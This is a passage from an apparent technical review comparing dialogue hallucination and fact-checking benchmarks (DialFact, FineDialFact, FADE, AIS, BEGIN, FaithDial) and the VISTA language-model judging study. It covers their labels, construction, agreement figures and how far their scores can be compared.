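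The last column is weak evidence for the gate. Its scores are barely above the 33% a constant answer would get, and F1 for supported claims never exceeds 5%, so the system rarely recognised a true claim. The figures aren't comparable with Aug-WoW's 51.6%, because the verdict model received only one passage and Aug-WoW received up to five sentences. The improvement with gold evidence is more convincing, since it also appeared when the verdict model saw from zero to eight earlier turns.

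The same experiment gives another reason to doubt that history helps the model reach a verdict. With gold evidence and the original claims, accuracy was 65.3% with no history and 62.7% with two turns, so extra conversation can be a distraction when the model already has the right evidence.

### Splitting replies into smaller claims

Rewriting a claim makes it clearer, but the whole reply still gets one verdict. *FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits each reply into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. The Niagara reply would then get credit for two waterfalls but not for the third.

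Chen and colleagues used conversations from OpenDialKG and from HybriDialogue, a collection of information-seeking conversations based on text and tables. They had several language models write new replies and mixed these with the datasets' own. They asked the models for accurate replies, so the models' errors arose naturally, unlike DialFact's negations and substitutions. A Llama model split the replies into facts, and a search program fetched Wikipedia passages for each one. Two annotators then chose the relevant passages and labelled the fact, and a third settled disagreements.

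The result is 1,000 labelled facts, of which 381 are supported, 97 are refuted and 522 are NEI. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.62 for HybriDialogue and 0.63 for OpenDialKG. Some disagreement therefore remained even with smaller claims, though these figures can't be compared directly with DialFact's because the measure and data differ.

Splitting can go wrong. Annotators rated 100 of the splits from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the average was 0.88. In one bad case, a list of regional television channels became fragments such as "BBC One Scotland", which can't be true or false.

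GPT-4o had the highest F1 on both halves when its prompt included worked examples with reasoning, scoring 0.75 on HybriDialogue and 0.86 on OpenDialKG. The version that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026 gives 0.74 for HybriDialogue. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Small differences between models mean little because HybriDialogue has only 55 refuted facts and OpenDialKG has 42.

Some labels depend on how exact a statement has to be. One reply gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while the evidence gives 80,698, and annotators labelled the reply "refuted". The model Qwen3-32B gave the same label at first, but when its prompt included worked examples, it treated 80,000 as a reasonable rounding. Chen and colleagues consider the second answer a reasoning error, though many people would round the number the same way in conversation.

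FineDialFact puts opinions, questions and unclear statements under NEI, together with factual claims that lack evidence. Lewis and colleagues object that this hides the difference between a subjective remark and an unsupported claim. DialFact has the same three verdicts but preserves that difference with a separate label for replies that contain nothing to check.

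## FADE: planting wrong entities in dialogue

Das and colleagues left most of FADE's labelling to a program. It replaces an entity (a person, film, book, place or other named thing) in a human-written reply, labels the reply hallucinated and records which words it changed. Replies that it leaves alone count as clean. Some of DialFact's false claims also came from a program that swapped one name for another, but people labelled every result.

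### OpenDialKG

FADE's evidence consists of triples from a knowledge graph, such as [Persuasion, written by, Jane Austen]. Triples that share an entity form a path, such as the one from *Persuasion* to Jane Austen to *Emma*. Each step along a path is a hop, and an entity's one-hop neighbourhood is the set of triples it appears in.

The conversations come from *OpenDialKG* (2019), a corpus of about 15,000 human dialogues linked to a graph of more than a million facts. The graph is part of Freebase, a public database, and has about 101,000 entities and 1,357 kinds of relation. One worker opened the conversation by talking about a given entity. The other saw paths of one or two hops from that entity and could either use them to write an accurate reply or ignore them and just chat.

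Many turns therefore have no evidence. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), which FADE extends, kept only the 29,222 of 77,430 examples that had a path.

### Eight kinds of wrong entity

Dziri and colleagues had divided hallucinations into two kinds. Extrinsic hallucinations bring in something from outside the relevant part of the graph, and intrinsic ones misuse something inside it. Das and colleagues split these two kinds into eight narrower ones.

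Suppose one speaker has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and asks who wrote *Persuasion*. The correct reply is "Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion*", and the program replaces "Jane Austen".

| Type | Source of the wrong entity | Altered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Outside Austen's neighbourhood, same type, similar to Austen | George Eliot wrote *Persuasion*. |
| Extrinsic-hard | Outside, same type, very different | Usain Bolt wrote *Persuasion*. |
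| Extrinsic-grouped | Outside, a related type (here an organisation) | Penguin Books wrote *Persuasion*. |
| Intrinsic-soft | Inside Austen's neighbourhood, closely related | *Sense and Sensibility* wrote *Persuasion*. |
| Intrinsic-hard | Inside, distantly related | England wrote *Persuasion*. |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Inside, and already mentioned in the conversation | *Pride and Prejudice* wrote *Persuasion*. |
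| History-corrupted, extrinsic | An earlier turn now says *Middlemarch* instead of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reply has an extrinsic error | George Eliot wrote *Persuasion*. |
| History-corrupted, intrinsic | An earlier turn now says "Elizabeth Bennet" instead of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reply has an intrinsic error | England wrote *Persuasion*. |

"Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" describe where the wrong entity came from, not whether the evidence refutes the reply. The first error is extrinsic because George Eliot is outside Austen's neighbourhood, but the triple about *Persuasion* is enough to refute the reply.

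The intrinsic replies in the table are absurd, partly because of the example chosen, but also because an entity's neighbours in the graph are often a different type of thing and the program doesn't require the replacement to match. Das and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic-soft type by replacing the director Christopher Nolan with the film *The Dark Knight Rises*. In the resulting reply, a film directs another film, which a reader can reject without looking at any evidence.

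### How often GPT-2 made these errors

To find out whether a real system made such mistakes, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and sampled 200 replies with each of four decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word, and beam search compares several partial sentences. The other two methods use nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

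Two crowd workers labelled each reply, and a graduate student checked their work. The researchers rejected 21% of this work as poor. Krippendorff's alpha for the rest was 0.74. The table gives the percentage of replies with each kind of error.

| Decoding method | Extrinsic-soft | Other extrinsic | All intrinsic | Total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 21.1 |
| Beam search | 8.8 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 20.6 |
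| Nucleus, 0.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 36.9 |

Extrinsic-soft errors were the most common type under every method and made up about 45% of the total. GPT-2 usually erred by naming something plausible but wrong. The rarer types each appeared in only 1% or 2% of replies, too few to rank them reliably. The difference between the two nucleus settings could also be due to chance, since there were only 200 replies for each.

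Workers were instructed to judge whether a reply contained "irrelevant phrase(s)", which isn't quite the same as unsupported ones. A name that suited the conversation but wasn't in the graph might have passed. The wording may not have mattered much, though. Dziri and colleagues had asked about the triples directly in their own study of GPT-2 and found hallucinations in 21% to 33% of replies with the same four methods.

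### How the program chooses a replacement

For extrinsic errors, the program searches the whole graph for a substitute:

1. It sorts the entities by type, such as person, organisation or work of art, and builds a separate search index for each type.
2. It joins all of an entity's triples into a short document. Jane Austen's document would list her novels, her nationality and so on.
3. To replace Austen, it takes her triples and turns each one into three queries by reordering the subject, relation and object.
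4. It scores every document in the index with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards documents for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. It then averages the scores over the queries.
5. The highest-scoring entity gives a soft error and the lowest-scoring one a hard error. For a grouped error, the program searches the index of a related type and takes the highest score.
6. If the winner is the original entity, is in its neighbourhood or has already come up in the conversation, the program moves on to the next candidate.

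George Eliot's document would share many words with Austen's, so she would score highly. Usain Bolt's would share few.

For intrinsic errors, the candidates come from the original entity's own neighbourhood, and the program ranks the triples there by a weighted sum:

Score(Q, t) = β · cos(q, n) + (1 − β) · BM25(Q, t)

Q is the original triple, t is a candidate triple, q and n are vectors that represent them, and β is between 0 and 1. The cosine is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Each vector is a weighted sum of GPT-2's representations of the subject, relation and object:

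q = Σ [ε / (p + ε)] · v

Here v is the representation of one term, p is its frequency, and ε is 0.0002. A term with a frequency of 0.0002 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a frequency of 0.01 gets about 0.02, so common terms hardly count. A soft error uses the entity in the highest-scoring triple, and a hard error uses the one in the lowest-scoring triple. A repetitive error uses the highest-scoring entity that someone has already mentioned.

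A cosine can't exceed 1, but BM25 scores, which measure shared words, have no upper limit. Das and colleagues don't mention rescaling the BM25 scores. Without rescaling, shared words probably decide most of these choices.

To make a history-corrupted example, the program applies the same substitutions to entities in the last few turns, changing at least half of those turns. It then plants the same kind of error in the reply. By definition, the false history should influence the error in the reply, but the program plants both.

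The program could alter only 8,534 to 22,858 of the 77,430 replies, depending on the type of error, because many entities have no usable path in the graph.

### Four mixtures and a set checked by people

Each of the eight types has its own dataset. Das and colleagues also made four mixed datasets by drawing examples at random from all eight. The table shows the composition of each mixture in percent.

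| Mixture | Clean | Extrinsic-soft | Extrinsic-hard | Extrinsic-grouped | Three intrinsic types together | Both history-corrupted types together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 72.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Balanced | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Extrinsic+ | 37.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Intrinsic+ | 40.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 28.1 | 12.5 |

The "observed" subset has a misleading name. Its proportions are the averages from the GPT-2 study, but people wrote its replies and a program planted the errors. Lewis and colleagues describe their FADE sample for VISTA as GPT-2 replies with human-verified labels, but they also report in the same paper that they took the sample from the observed subset and that FADE's errors are synthetic.

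The second description is correct for the observed subset. The sample also has 639 labelled turns, while FADE's human-verified set has only 500 examples, of which just 200 are GPT-2 replies. The VISTA results on FADE, where no method scored above about 66%, therefore measure how well checkers separate planted errors from untouched human replies.

To build the verified set, Das and colleagues had at least three workers label 150 test examples from each mixture. Alpha was 0.88 among the workers and 0.76 between the workers and the program's labels. The set combines 300 of these 600 examples with 200 replies from the GPT-2 study.

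### Detection results

Das and colleagues trained three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on two tasks: deciding whether a reply contains a hallucination and marking the hallucinated words. Each model receives the reply, the triples and up to four earlier turns.

The main results are F1 scores of 90.75% for whole replies and 75.59% for locating the wrong entities. Both come from the extrinsic+ mixture, which has the smallest share of clean replies.

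| Mixture | F1, wrong entities (%) | F1, whole replies (%) | F1 from flagging every reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 63.4 | 77.7 | 43 |
| Balanced | 73.4 | 88.2 | 67 |
| Intrinsic+ | 75.1 | 90.2 | 75 |
| Extrinsic+ | 75.6 | 90.8 | 77 |

This F1 covers only the hallucinated label, so it rises when hallucinations are more common, as the last column shows (its figures follow from the mixing proportions). The extrinsic+ detector also raises more false alarms. Judging by its published scores, it flags about 27% of clean replies, compared with 15% for the detector trained and tested on the observed mixture. The proportions partly explain the lower F1 on observed data, although Das and colleagues attribute it to the large share of extrinsic-soft errors.

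Extrinsic-soft errors were the type GPT-2 produced most often and the hardest to detect. When each error type had its own dataset and detector, F1 for whole replies was 74.8% for extrinsic-soft errors and between 87% and 91% for the other types. The similarity between the original and replacement entities may not be the only reason. About 97% of replies with extrinsic-hard errors contain several replaced entities, compared with 4% of those with extrinsic-soft errors, so the detector for extrinsic-hard errors had more chances to find a mistake.

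On the verified set, the best detector reached 94.0% for whole replies and 85.7% for entities. A detector trained on the two simpler substitutions from *Neural Path Hunter* reached 83.8% and 68.2%. But 300 of the 500 examples came from the same programs that produced the training data for FADE's detectors. Das and colleagues don't report separate scores for the other 200, which are GPT-2 replies, so performance on natural errors could be much weaker than the average.

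Classifiers trained on other data did badly on this set, with F1 scores of 12.5% for MNLI, 15.4% for BEGIN and 22.1% for FaithDial. Das and colleagues conclude that these models can't recognise misplaced entities. The format probably also contributed, because the models were trained on prose but tested on triples. If hallucinations are about as common in this set as in its sources, flagging every reply would give an F1 score of about 58%, so the classifiers must have missed most of the hallucinations.

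Transfer in the other direction was also weak. Without training on either benchmark, the best FADE-trained model scored 55.1% on BEGIN and 71.4% on FaithDial, compared with 61.1% and 81.6% for the MNLI classifier from the FaithDial study. Das and colleagues list all four figures as F1 scores, but the MNLI figures are accuracies, so the gaps of 6 and 10 points are only approximate. The paper concludes that FADE-trained models generalise well, which is hard to reconcile with their scoring below a general NLI classifier. Das and colleagues acknowledge in their results section that BEGIN and FaithDial mostly contain other kinds of hallucination.

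### Are unaltered replies clean?

Planting errors costs almost nothing per example, and researchers know exactly which words are wrong, whereas human annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Researchers had used the same method for news summaries, and *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) notes that it assumes the alterations produce useful errors and the original texts are factual.

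The second assumption is doubtful for OpenDialKG. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of its replies mention entities that neither the history nor the one-hop graph supports. Some of those entities may be two hops away, and so in the evidence the worker saw, but many replies that FADE counts as clean probably contain unsupported names. FADE labels a reply clean if a human recommends a film that isn't in the triples, but hallucinated if the program replaces that film with another that isn't in them either.

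A detector trained on such data may learn to spot names that look out of place without checking whether the evidence supports them. The detector in *Neural Path Hunter*, trained on altered and unaltered OpenDialKG replies, flagged only 5.2% of the human replies in its test data. That is far below 54.8%, although the two figures may cover different parts of the corpus.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

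Dziri and colleagues also tested the *Neural Path Hunter* detector directly, on 500 real GPT-2 replies in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The detector's precision was 83%, but it missed about two-fifths of what people had marked. Its F1 was 70% when trained on both kinds of substitution, compared with 56% for extrinsic errors alone and 38% for intrinsic errors alone.

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) tested how well FADE trains a detector to find a newer model's hallucinations. They had GPT-4 write replies to OpenDialKG conversations, and crowd workers judged whether the history and triples fully supported them. A small T5 model trained on FADE reached a macro F1 of 0.625 on 312 of these replies. It reached 0.702 when trained on HaluEval, in which a language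 model wrote the hallucinated replies, and 0.762 when trained on GPT-4 replies that GPT-4 had rewritten into faithful and hallucinated versions.

One reason is that FADE's errors differ from GPT-4's. New entities accounted for 67.5% of the FADE errors that Zhang and colleagues examined but only 5% of GPT-4's. In 54% of its errors, GPT-4 named the right thing but said something unsupported about it. In the Austen example, such a reply would name her correctly and add that she wrote *Persuasion* in six months. FADE's program never makes this kind of error, because it only replaces entities.

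Zhang and colleagues also question whether human replies are free of hallucinations, and one of their experiments shows that assuming replies are clean can lower performance. When they used GPT-4's original replies as the faithful examples, without rewriting them first, macro F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683. In a sample of 100 of those replies, 59 contained hallucinations.

Results from other fields are mixed. *HalOmi* (2023) compares natural and artificially induced errors in machine translation and warns that conclusions about detectors drawn from one kind of error are unlikely to hold for the other. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues more generally that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that how the benchmark obtains its errors limits what the score can show.

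*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a better result for detectors trained on planted errors in scientific peer reviews. In 1,161 real reviews, one of these detectors found all 20 genuine hallucinations. It also flagged 22.1% of the rest, or about 250 false alarms, so it could reduce how much a person has to read, but a person would still need to check what it flagged.

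## How the five benchmarks label the same reply

The table compares how researchers built the five benchmarks, which explains most of the disagreements between their labels.

| | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | DialFact | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people or programs judge** | The whole reply | The whole reply | The whole reply | The whole reply, called a claim | The whole reply and the words in it |
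| **Who or what wrote the replies** | Dialogue systems, plus human reference replies | Four dialogue systems | Crowd workers, who edited replies from Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) | Programs (half) and crowd workers (half) | Crowd workers, with names later replaced by a program |
| **Evidence** | The passage or sentence supplied | The text supplied | The sentence supplied | Sentences from anywhere in Wikipedia | Knowledge-graph triples |
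| **Labels** | Interpretable or not, then attributable or not | Fully attributable, generic, not attributable | Faithful, hallucination, partial hallucination, generic, uncooperative | Supported, refuted, not enough information (NEI), with a separate mark for nothing to check | Clean, or one of eight kinds of wrong entity |
| **Who labelled** | Five trained annotators per reply | Three trained annotators per reply | Ten trained crowd workers | Usually two or three crowd workers per claim | A program, with people checking a sample |
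| **Size** | About 2,400 dialogue replies | 12,288 replies | 5,649 dialogues | 22,245 claims | Twelve datasets built from 77,430 replies |
| **Intended use** | Rating systems | Testing metrics | Training and testing systems that write replies | Testing fact-checkers | Training and testing detectors |

### One question, six replies

Suppose a user asks, "What can you tell me about *Dracula*?" The evidence is the sentence "*Dracula* is a Gothic horror novel by the Irish author Bram Stoker, published in 1897." For FADE, the same facts would be triples such as [Dracula, written by, Bram Stoker]. The table applies each benchmark's written rules to six possible replies. "Uncertain" means the rules don't determine the label.

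| Reply | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | DialFact | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's an 1897 horror story by Bram Stoker, an Irish writer. | Attributable | Fully attributable | Faithful | Supported | Clean |
| Part of it takes place in Whitby. | Not attributable | Not attributable | Hallucination | Supported, if the worker finds the evidence | Uncertain |
| Mary Shelley wrote it. | Not attributable | Not attributable | Hallucination | Refuted | Hallucinated |
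| I think it's a wonderful book. | Not attributable | Not attributable | Hallucination | NEI, nothing to check | Clean |
| I don't know about that. | Uncertain | Generic | Generic | NEI, nothing to check | Clean |
| Did you know that its author was Irish? | Not attributable, by the definition | Uncertain | Faithful | Supported | Clean |

All five benchmarks accept the first reply and reject the one about Mary Shelley, but only DialFact's label for the rejected reply means that the evidence shows it to be false.

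The Whitby reply is true, but the evidence sentence doesn't mention the town, so the reply fails under AIS, BEGIN and FaithDial. DialFact's workers can search Wikipedia. A worker who reads about the novel's plot will probably find Whitby and choose "supported", but one who misses it will choose NEI.

FADE's definition and its procedure label Whitby differently. Das and colleagues define text that matches no valid triple as an extrinsic hallucination. But if a crowd worker had written this reply and the program had not changed it, the dataset would count it as clean. The program replaces names, so it cannot alter a true statement without one, such as that the book consists largely of letters and diaries.

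AIS, BEGIN and FaithDial treat an opinion as information that needs support, so a reply with an unsupported opinion fails. In their instructions for AIS raters, Rashkin and colleagues reject an example reply that calls Louis XIV "a very good person" because the source doesn't support that opinion. BEGIN's instructions list personal stories and opinions as unsupported information. FaithDial's workers also had to look for unsupported opinions, but an opinion could pass if the evidence backed it.

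DialFact sets personal remarks aside instead. Its instructions include an example in which a speaker says they have mostly used hunting for pest control. Wikipedia could confirm that hunting controls pests, but the instructions treat the reply as a personal detail.

FADE checks the names in the reply and ignores the opinion. In one task from its instructions, a speaker prefers tennis to cricket and then names the cricketer Gautam Gambhir as a favourite player, although the graph path leads to Venus Williams. The error is the wrong name, so with Williams's name instead, the reply would have no error under FADE, even though it would still express a personal preference that AIS and BEGIN don't accept.

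In BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues give "I don't know about that" as an example of a generic reply. They consider it better for a system to admit ignorance than to mislead the user. FaithDial's rules also make the reply generic, but the worker then has to add something from the evidence. In one edited reply, the wizard has no rap artists to recommend and instead tells the user that rap's precursor is the West African griot tradition.

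AIS has no such category. If its definition is read literally, the reply is not attributable, because a sentence about *Dracula* doesn't establish what the system knows. But raters judge whether the source supports all the information in the reply, and they could reasonably decide that there is no information to check. One published example that begins "i'm not sure" was rated not attributable, but it also makes a claim about domesticated horses, so it doesn't show how raters would treat an admission of ignorance on its own.

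The last reply is a question that assumes the author was Irish, which the evidence supports. The formal AIS definition excludes questions, but the instructions for dialogue raters don't cover them, so a rater might mark the reply as attributable.

BEGIN uses the AIS definition, but under its instructions annotators check only whether the document supports the information in the reply, which it does here. The BEGIN paper labels "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" generic, but that question conveys almost no information, so it is a poor guide to labeling this reply.

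FaithDial and DialFact both accept facts phrased as questions. One way FaithDial's editors paraphrased evidence was to turn a statement into a question, and they often wrote "did you know". DialFact's instructions forbid its writers to use that phrase because it makes the speaker sound like a know-it-all. A detector trained on FaithDial could therefore learn to associate the phrase with faithful replies, though it would rarely appear in DialFact's human-written claims.

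### Merging the labels

To test one checker on several benchmarks, researchers have to merge their labels into categories such as "supported" and "not supported". Lewis and colleagues, for example, report how accurately VISTA and other methods detect unverifiable turns in AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and FADE.

Merging labels removes the distinction between false replies and harmless ones. Merging DialFact's labels puts "Mary Shelley wrote it", "I think it's a wonderful book" and "I don't know about that" all under "not supported", though only the first misinforms the user. A developer who sees that 30% of a system's replies are "not supported" can't tell whether the system is inventing facts or declining to answer.

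It also doesn't show how much of a reply is unsupported. The linguists found that similar shares of the human replies they read from WoW and CMU-DoG were at least partly unsupported, but 61.4% of the CMU-DoG replies were entirely unsupported, compared with 19.7% of the WoW replies.

Merging BEGIN's generic and unattributable labels into "not supported" can hide a fault in the metrics. Dziri and colleagues found that word-overlap and similarity metrics gave generic replies a lower median score than unattributable ones, so these metrics tend to score an invented fact above "I don't know".

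Gupta and colleagues combined "refuted" and NEI into "not supported" because their workers often confused the two, then scored the same models again. The table gives accuracy (%) with gold evidence. The first row shows the score from always giving the most common label.

| Model | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 33.4 | 66.6 |
| DECODE | 37.8 | 65.4 |
| DNLI | 43.3 | 48.1 |
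| VitaminC | 57.6 | 76.2 |
| CorefBERT | 61.4 | 72.3 |
| Colloquial | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Aug-WoW | 69.2 | 80.6 |

Every model's accuracy rises, because confusing "refuted" with NEI no longer counts as a mistake. But the constant answer gains more than any model, so Aug-WoW's lead over it shrinks from 36 points to 14. VitaminC also overtakes CorefBERT, and DECODE overtakes DNLI but remains worse than a constant answer. By macro F1 on the same two labels, CorefBERT is still ahead of VitaminC (71.8% against 67.7%), so which of the two is better depends on both the labels and the measure.

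### Converting one benchmark's labels into another's

A detailed label can sometimes be converted to a coarser one. For instance, FaithDial's partial hallucinations fit under BEGIN's "not attributable". Converting a coarse label to a more detailed one requires new annotation, because BEGIN uses "not attributable" whether or not the reply contradicts the evidence.

Labels that look equivalent can also differ. DialFact's "supported" is close to AIS's "attributable" if the source is the set of sentences that DialFact's workers chose. But those workers ignored the opinion in the claim that Them Crooked Vultures was "not one of" Dave Grohl's best groups, while AIS raters would have to reject the claim because of that opinion. FADE's planted errors can usually be treated as unattributable, but it isn't safe to assume that its clean replies are attributable.

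Even BEGIN's "fully attributable" label differs slightly from the AIS verdict, because BEGIN has no separate test of whether a reply is interpretable. Dziri and colleagues left it out on the grounds that more than 90% of the dialogue replies in the AIS study had passed that test. But only five of the ten dialogue systems in that study scored above 90%. The original WoW system scored 84.4%, and four versions of T5 scored below 60%.

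### Why the scores don't combine

Suppose a checker applies the formal AIS definition literally and never makes a mistake. Of the six *Dracula* replies, it accepts only the first. With labels merged, it agrees with DialFact on four of the six if the worker finds the evidence about Whitby, and with FADE on two or three. Six invented replies can't show how much these differences would lower its scores on real data, but they do show that a checker can score low on another benchmark and still be good at its own task.

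The mix of labels also makes averages misleading. If BEGIN's generic replies count as unsupported, a program that rejects every reply is 76.5% accurate on BEGIN. On FADE's balanced mixture, where half the replies are clean, the same program is 50% accurate. A checker that scores 75% on both benchmarks is therefore slightly worse than that program on BEGIN and 25 points better on FADE, but its 75% average doesn't show this difference. For the same reason, a higher score on FADE than on BEGIN doesn't show that a checker is better at finding wrong names than at judging support.

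Another problem is that AIS percentages usually describe the system that wrote the replies. If 92% of a system's replies are attributable, that figure isn't comparable to a detector's 92% accuracy.

### Why the agreement figures aren't comparable

Researchers report how often annotators agreed on each benchmark, corrected for chance, but the annotators were doing different jobs.

| Benchmark | Agreement | What the annotators labelled |
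|---|---|---|
| AIS | Alpha of 0.76 and 0.79 | Whether replies were attributable, for QReCC and WoW |
| BEGIN | Alpha of 0.7 | System replies, with three labels |
| FaithDial | Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 | The original WoW replies, before editing |
| DialFact | Alpha of 0.68 and 0.58 | Human-written and generated claims, with three labels |
| FADE | Alpha of 0.74 | GPT-2 replies, after the researchers rejected 21% of the work |
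| FADE | Alpha of 0.88 | Samples from the four mixtures of altered and unaltered replies |

FADE has the highest agreement figure, but some of its inserted errors are absurd, which people should easily agree on. DialFact's workers had a harder job because they could add their own evidence, so two careful workers might disagree after reading different sentences.

FaithDial's 0.75 measures agreement on the labels workers gave the original replies, not on their edits. Dziri and colleagues had three new workers edit the same 500 replies, but found no straightforward way to compare the rewritten texts, so they took agreement on the labels as a sign that the edits were sound. That is plausible, but a worker can recognise a hallucination and still rewrite it badly.

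The number of labels also affects agreement. Two raters might label a large set of claims, each using "supported", "refuted" and NEI equally often. If they always agree on which claims are supported but choose between the other two labels at random, they disagree on a third of all claims. Random labelling would make them disagree on two-thirds, so alpha is 1 − (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. Merging "refuted" and NEI into one label would raise alpha to 1 for the same judgements. The gap between 0.79 for AIS and 0.68 for DialFact therefore doesn't show that the AIS raters were more careful.

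### Choosing a benchmark

A developer who wants to know how often a system makes claims its evidence doesn't support should use the AIS procedure on that system's own replies. The developer should decide beforehand how raters will treat questions, opinions and admissions of ignorance, since the published rules leave some of these cases open. If the system is meant to chat as well as inform, much of the chat will fail under strict AIS scoring.

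BEGIN is the better choice for testing an automatic metric, because its errors come from real systems and its generic label can be used to check whether the metric gives harmless replies low scores. It can't be used to test whether the metric catches contradictions, but DialFact can. DialFact is also the only one of the five that tests whether a checker can find its own evidence. It is less suitable for a system that has to stay within a supplied document, since its labels may be based on other pages.

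FaithDial suits someone training a system to stay within its evidence and to say something useful when that evidence doesn't answer the question. FADE suits developers whose systems draw on a knowledge graph, and who worry mainly about wrong names and want to know which words to correct. It is a poor test of whether a reply is supported in other respects.

A developer may also want to know how many of a system's unsupported statements are true. None of the five benchmarks can measure this alone, because each reply has to be checked twice, once against the supplied evidence, as in AIS, and once through a wider search, as in DialFact. The Whitby reply would fail the first check and pass the second.

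## How reliable the labels are, and how language models score against them

Language models now do much of the judging that trained raters used to do. Researchers test these models by comparing their judgments with a benchmark's labels, so a wrong label can cause a correct judgment to be counted as an error.

The broadest recent test is the VISTA study, which Lewis and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They tried eight language models as judges on AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and FADE, but not on DialFact.

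### Three ways to judge a reply

In one of the study's conversations, the apprentice is an accountant and asks what the wizard does. The wizard replies that it is an engineer but knows some accounting, for example that modern accounting was established in 1494. The evidence is that Luca Pacioli established the modern field of accounting in that year.

In the simplest method, the model reads the conversation, the evidence and the reply, and returns a single verdict of "faithful" or "hallucinated" with a short explanation. The prompt defines a hallucinated reply as one containing any factual claim that the evidence doesn't state or imply. The model has to decide whether being an engineer is such a claim.

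FActScore, a 2023 method designed for long standalone texts, has a model split the text into small claims and check each one against the source. The accounting reply makes three claims: the wizard is an engineer, the wizard knows some accounting, and modern accounting dates from 1494. The source supports only the last. FActScore normally reports the share of supported claims, but Lewis and colleagues counted a reply as unsupported if any of its claims failed. They also had it split each reply as a whole instead of sentence by sentence, which raised its scores.

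VISTA splits replies too, but the model reads the earlier conversation first, replaces pronouns with names and lists whatever the reply takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes two claims, one about embroidery and one about the speaker's ignorance. The model checks each claim against the evidence and a running list of claims from earlier turns, and gives it one of five labels:

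| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The evidence supports the claim | Modern accounting was established in 1494. |
| Contradicted | The evidence shows that the claim is false | Modern accounting was established in 1594. |
| Lacking evidence | The claim is factual, but the evidence doesn't settle it | Pacioli taught mathematics to Leonardo da Vinci. |
| Out of scope | The claim is an opinion, a recommendation, a personal experience or a conversational remark | The wizard is an engineer. |
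| Abstention | The speaker refuses to answer or admits not knowing | The wizard doesn't know where Pacioli was born. |

Replacing pronouns carries a risk here too. Park and Zubiaga recount that wrong substitutions in DialFact's claims sometimes changed which label was correct.

The five labels separate an invented fact from an opinion or an "I don't know". The four benchmarks can't test most of those distinctions, so Lewis and colleagues merged every label except "verified" into "unsupported" for the main comparison. The accounting reply is therefore counted as "unsupported", even though its only statement about accounting is correct.

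### Scores on the four benchmarks

The table shows GPT-5's accuracy (%) with each method. The last column is the approximate score from always choosing the more common label. It is based on label shares in the full datasets because the study doesn't report the shares for its samples.

| Benchmark | Replies | Single verdict | FActScore | VISTA | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 60.2 | Unknown, at least 50 |
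| BEGIN | 500 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 87.2 | 76 |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 71 to 79 |
| FADE | 639 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 73 |

The FaithDial sample consists of unedited replies from Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW). Its range depends on whether replies that are neither faithful nor hallucinated, such as generic ones, count as unsupported.

GPT-5 with VISTA clearly beats a constant answer only on BEGIN. On FADE, all three methods do worse than calling every reply clean. A judge that scores below a constant answer can still be useful, but these accuracies are much less impressive when compared with the last column.

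GPT-5's VISTA scores are also uncertain. To test whether the differences were due to chance, Lewis and colleagues counted the replies that one method got right and another got wrong. On AIS, only VISTA was right on 61 replies, and only the single verdict was right on 77. Those counts put VISTA at 54.2%, behind the single verdict, although the main results put it ahead. The same calculation gives 85.0% on BEGIN and 71.1% on FaithDial, which is no better than always giving the same answer on FaithDial.

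GPT-4o's scores are safer to rely on because its counts and main results agree. It scored higher with VISTA than with single verdicts: 63.0% versus 56.8% on AIS, 83.2% versus 70.4% on BEGIN, 80.0% versus 60.4% on FaithDial, and 64.2% versus 61.8% on FADE.

Much of VISTA's lead may come from the instructions given to the judge, because many of the unsupported WoW replies are opinions or personal remarks. Lewis and colleagues state that their single-verdict prompt includes an instruction to reject such content, but the prompt they print mentions only factual claims, so a judge that followed it literally could pass many of these replies. Qwen3-32B scored 35.9% on FaithDial with single verdicts, which is possible only if it passed at least about half of the unsupported replies. With VISTA it scored 75.7%.

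The single-verdict prompt also had no worked examples, while the other two methods did. VISTA's score on FaithDial fell by about 11 points without them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave nine worked examples to each of 12 language models, and 11 of the models became better at checking facts. Giving the single-verdict judge examples would have made the comparison fairer. Even without them, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher with single verdicts than with VISTA on BEGIN (79.0% against 77.4%) and FaithDial (72.9% against 72.4%).

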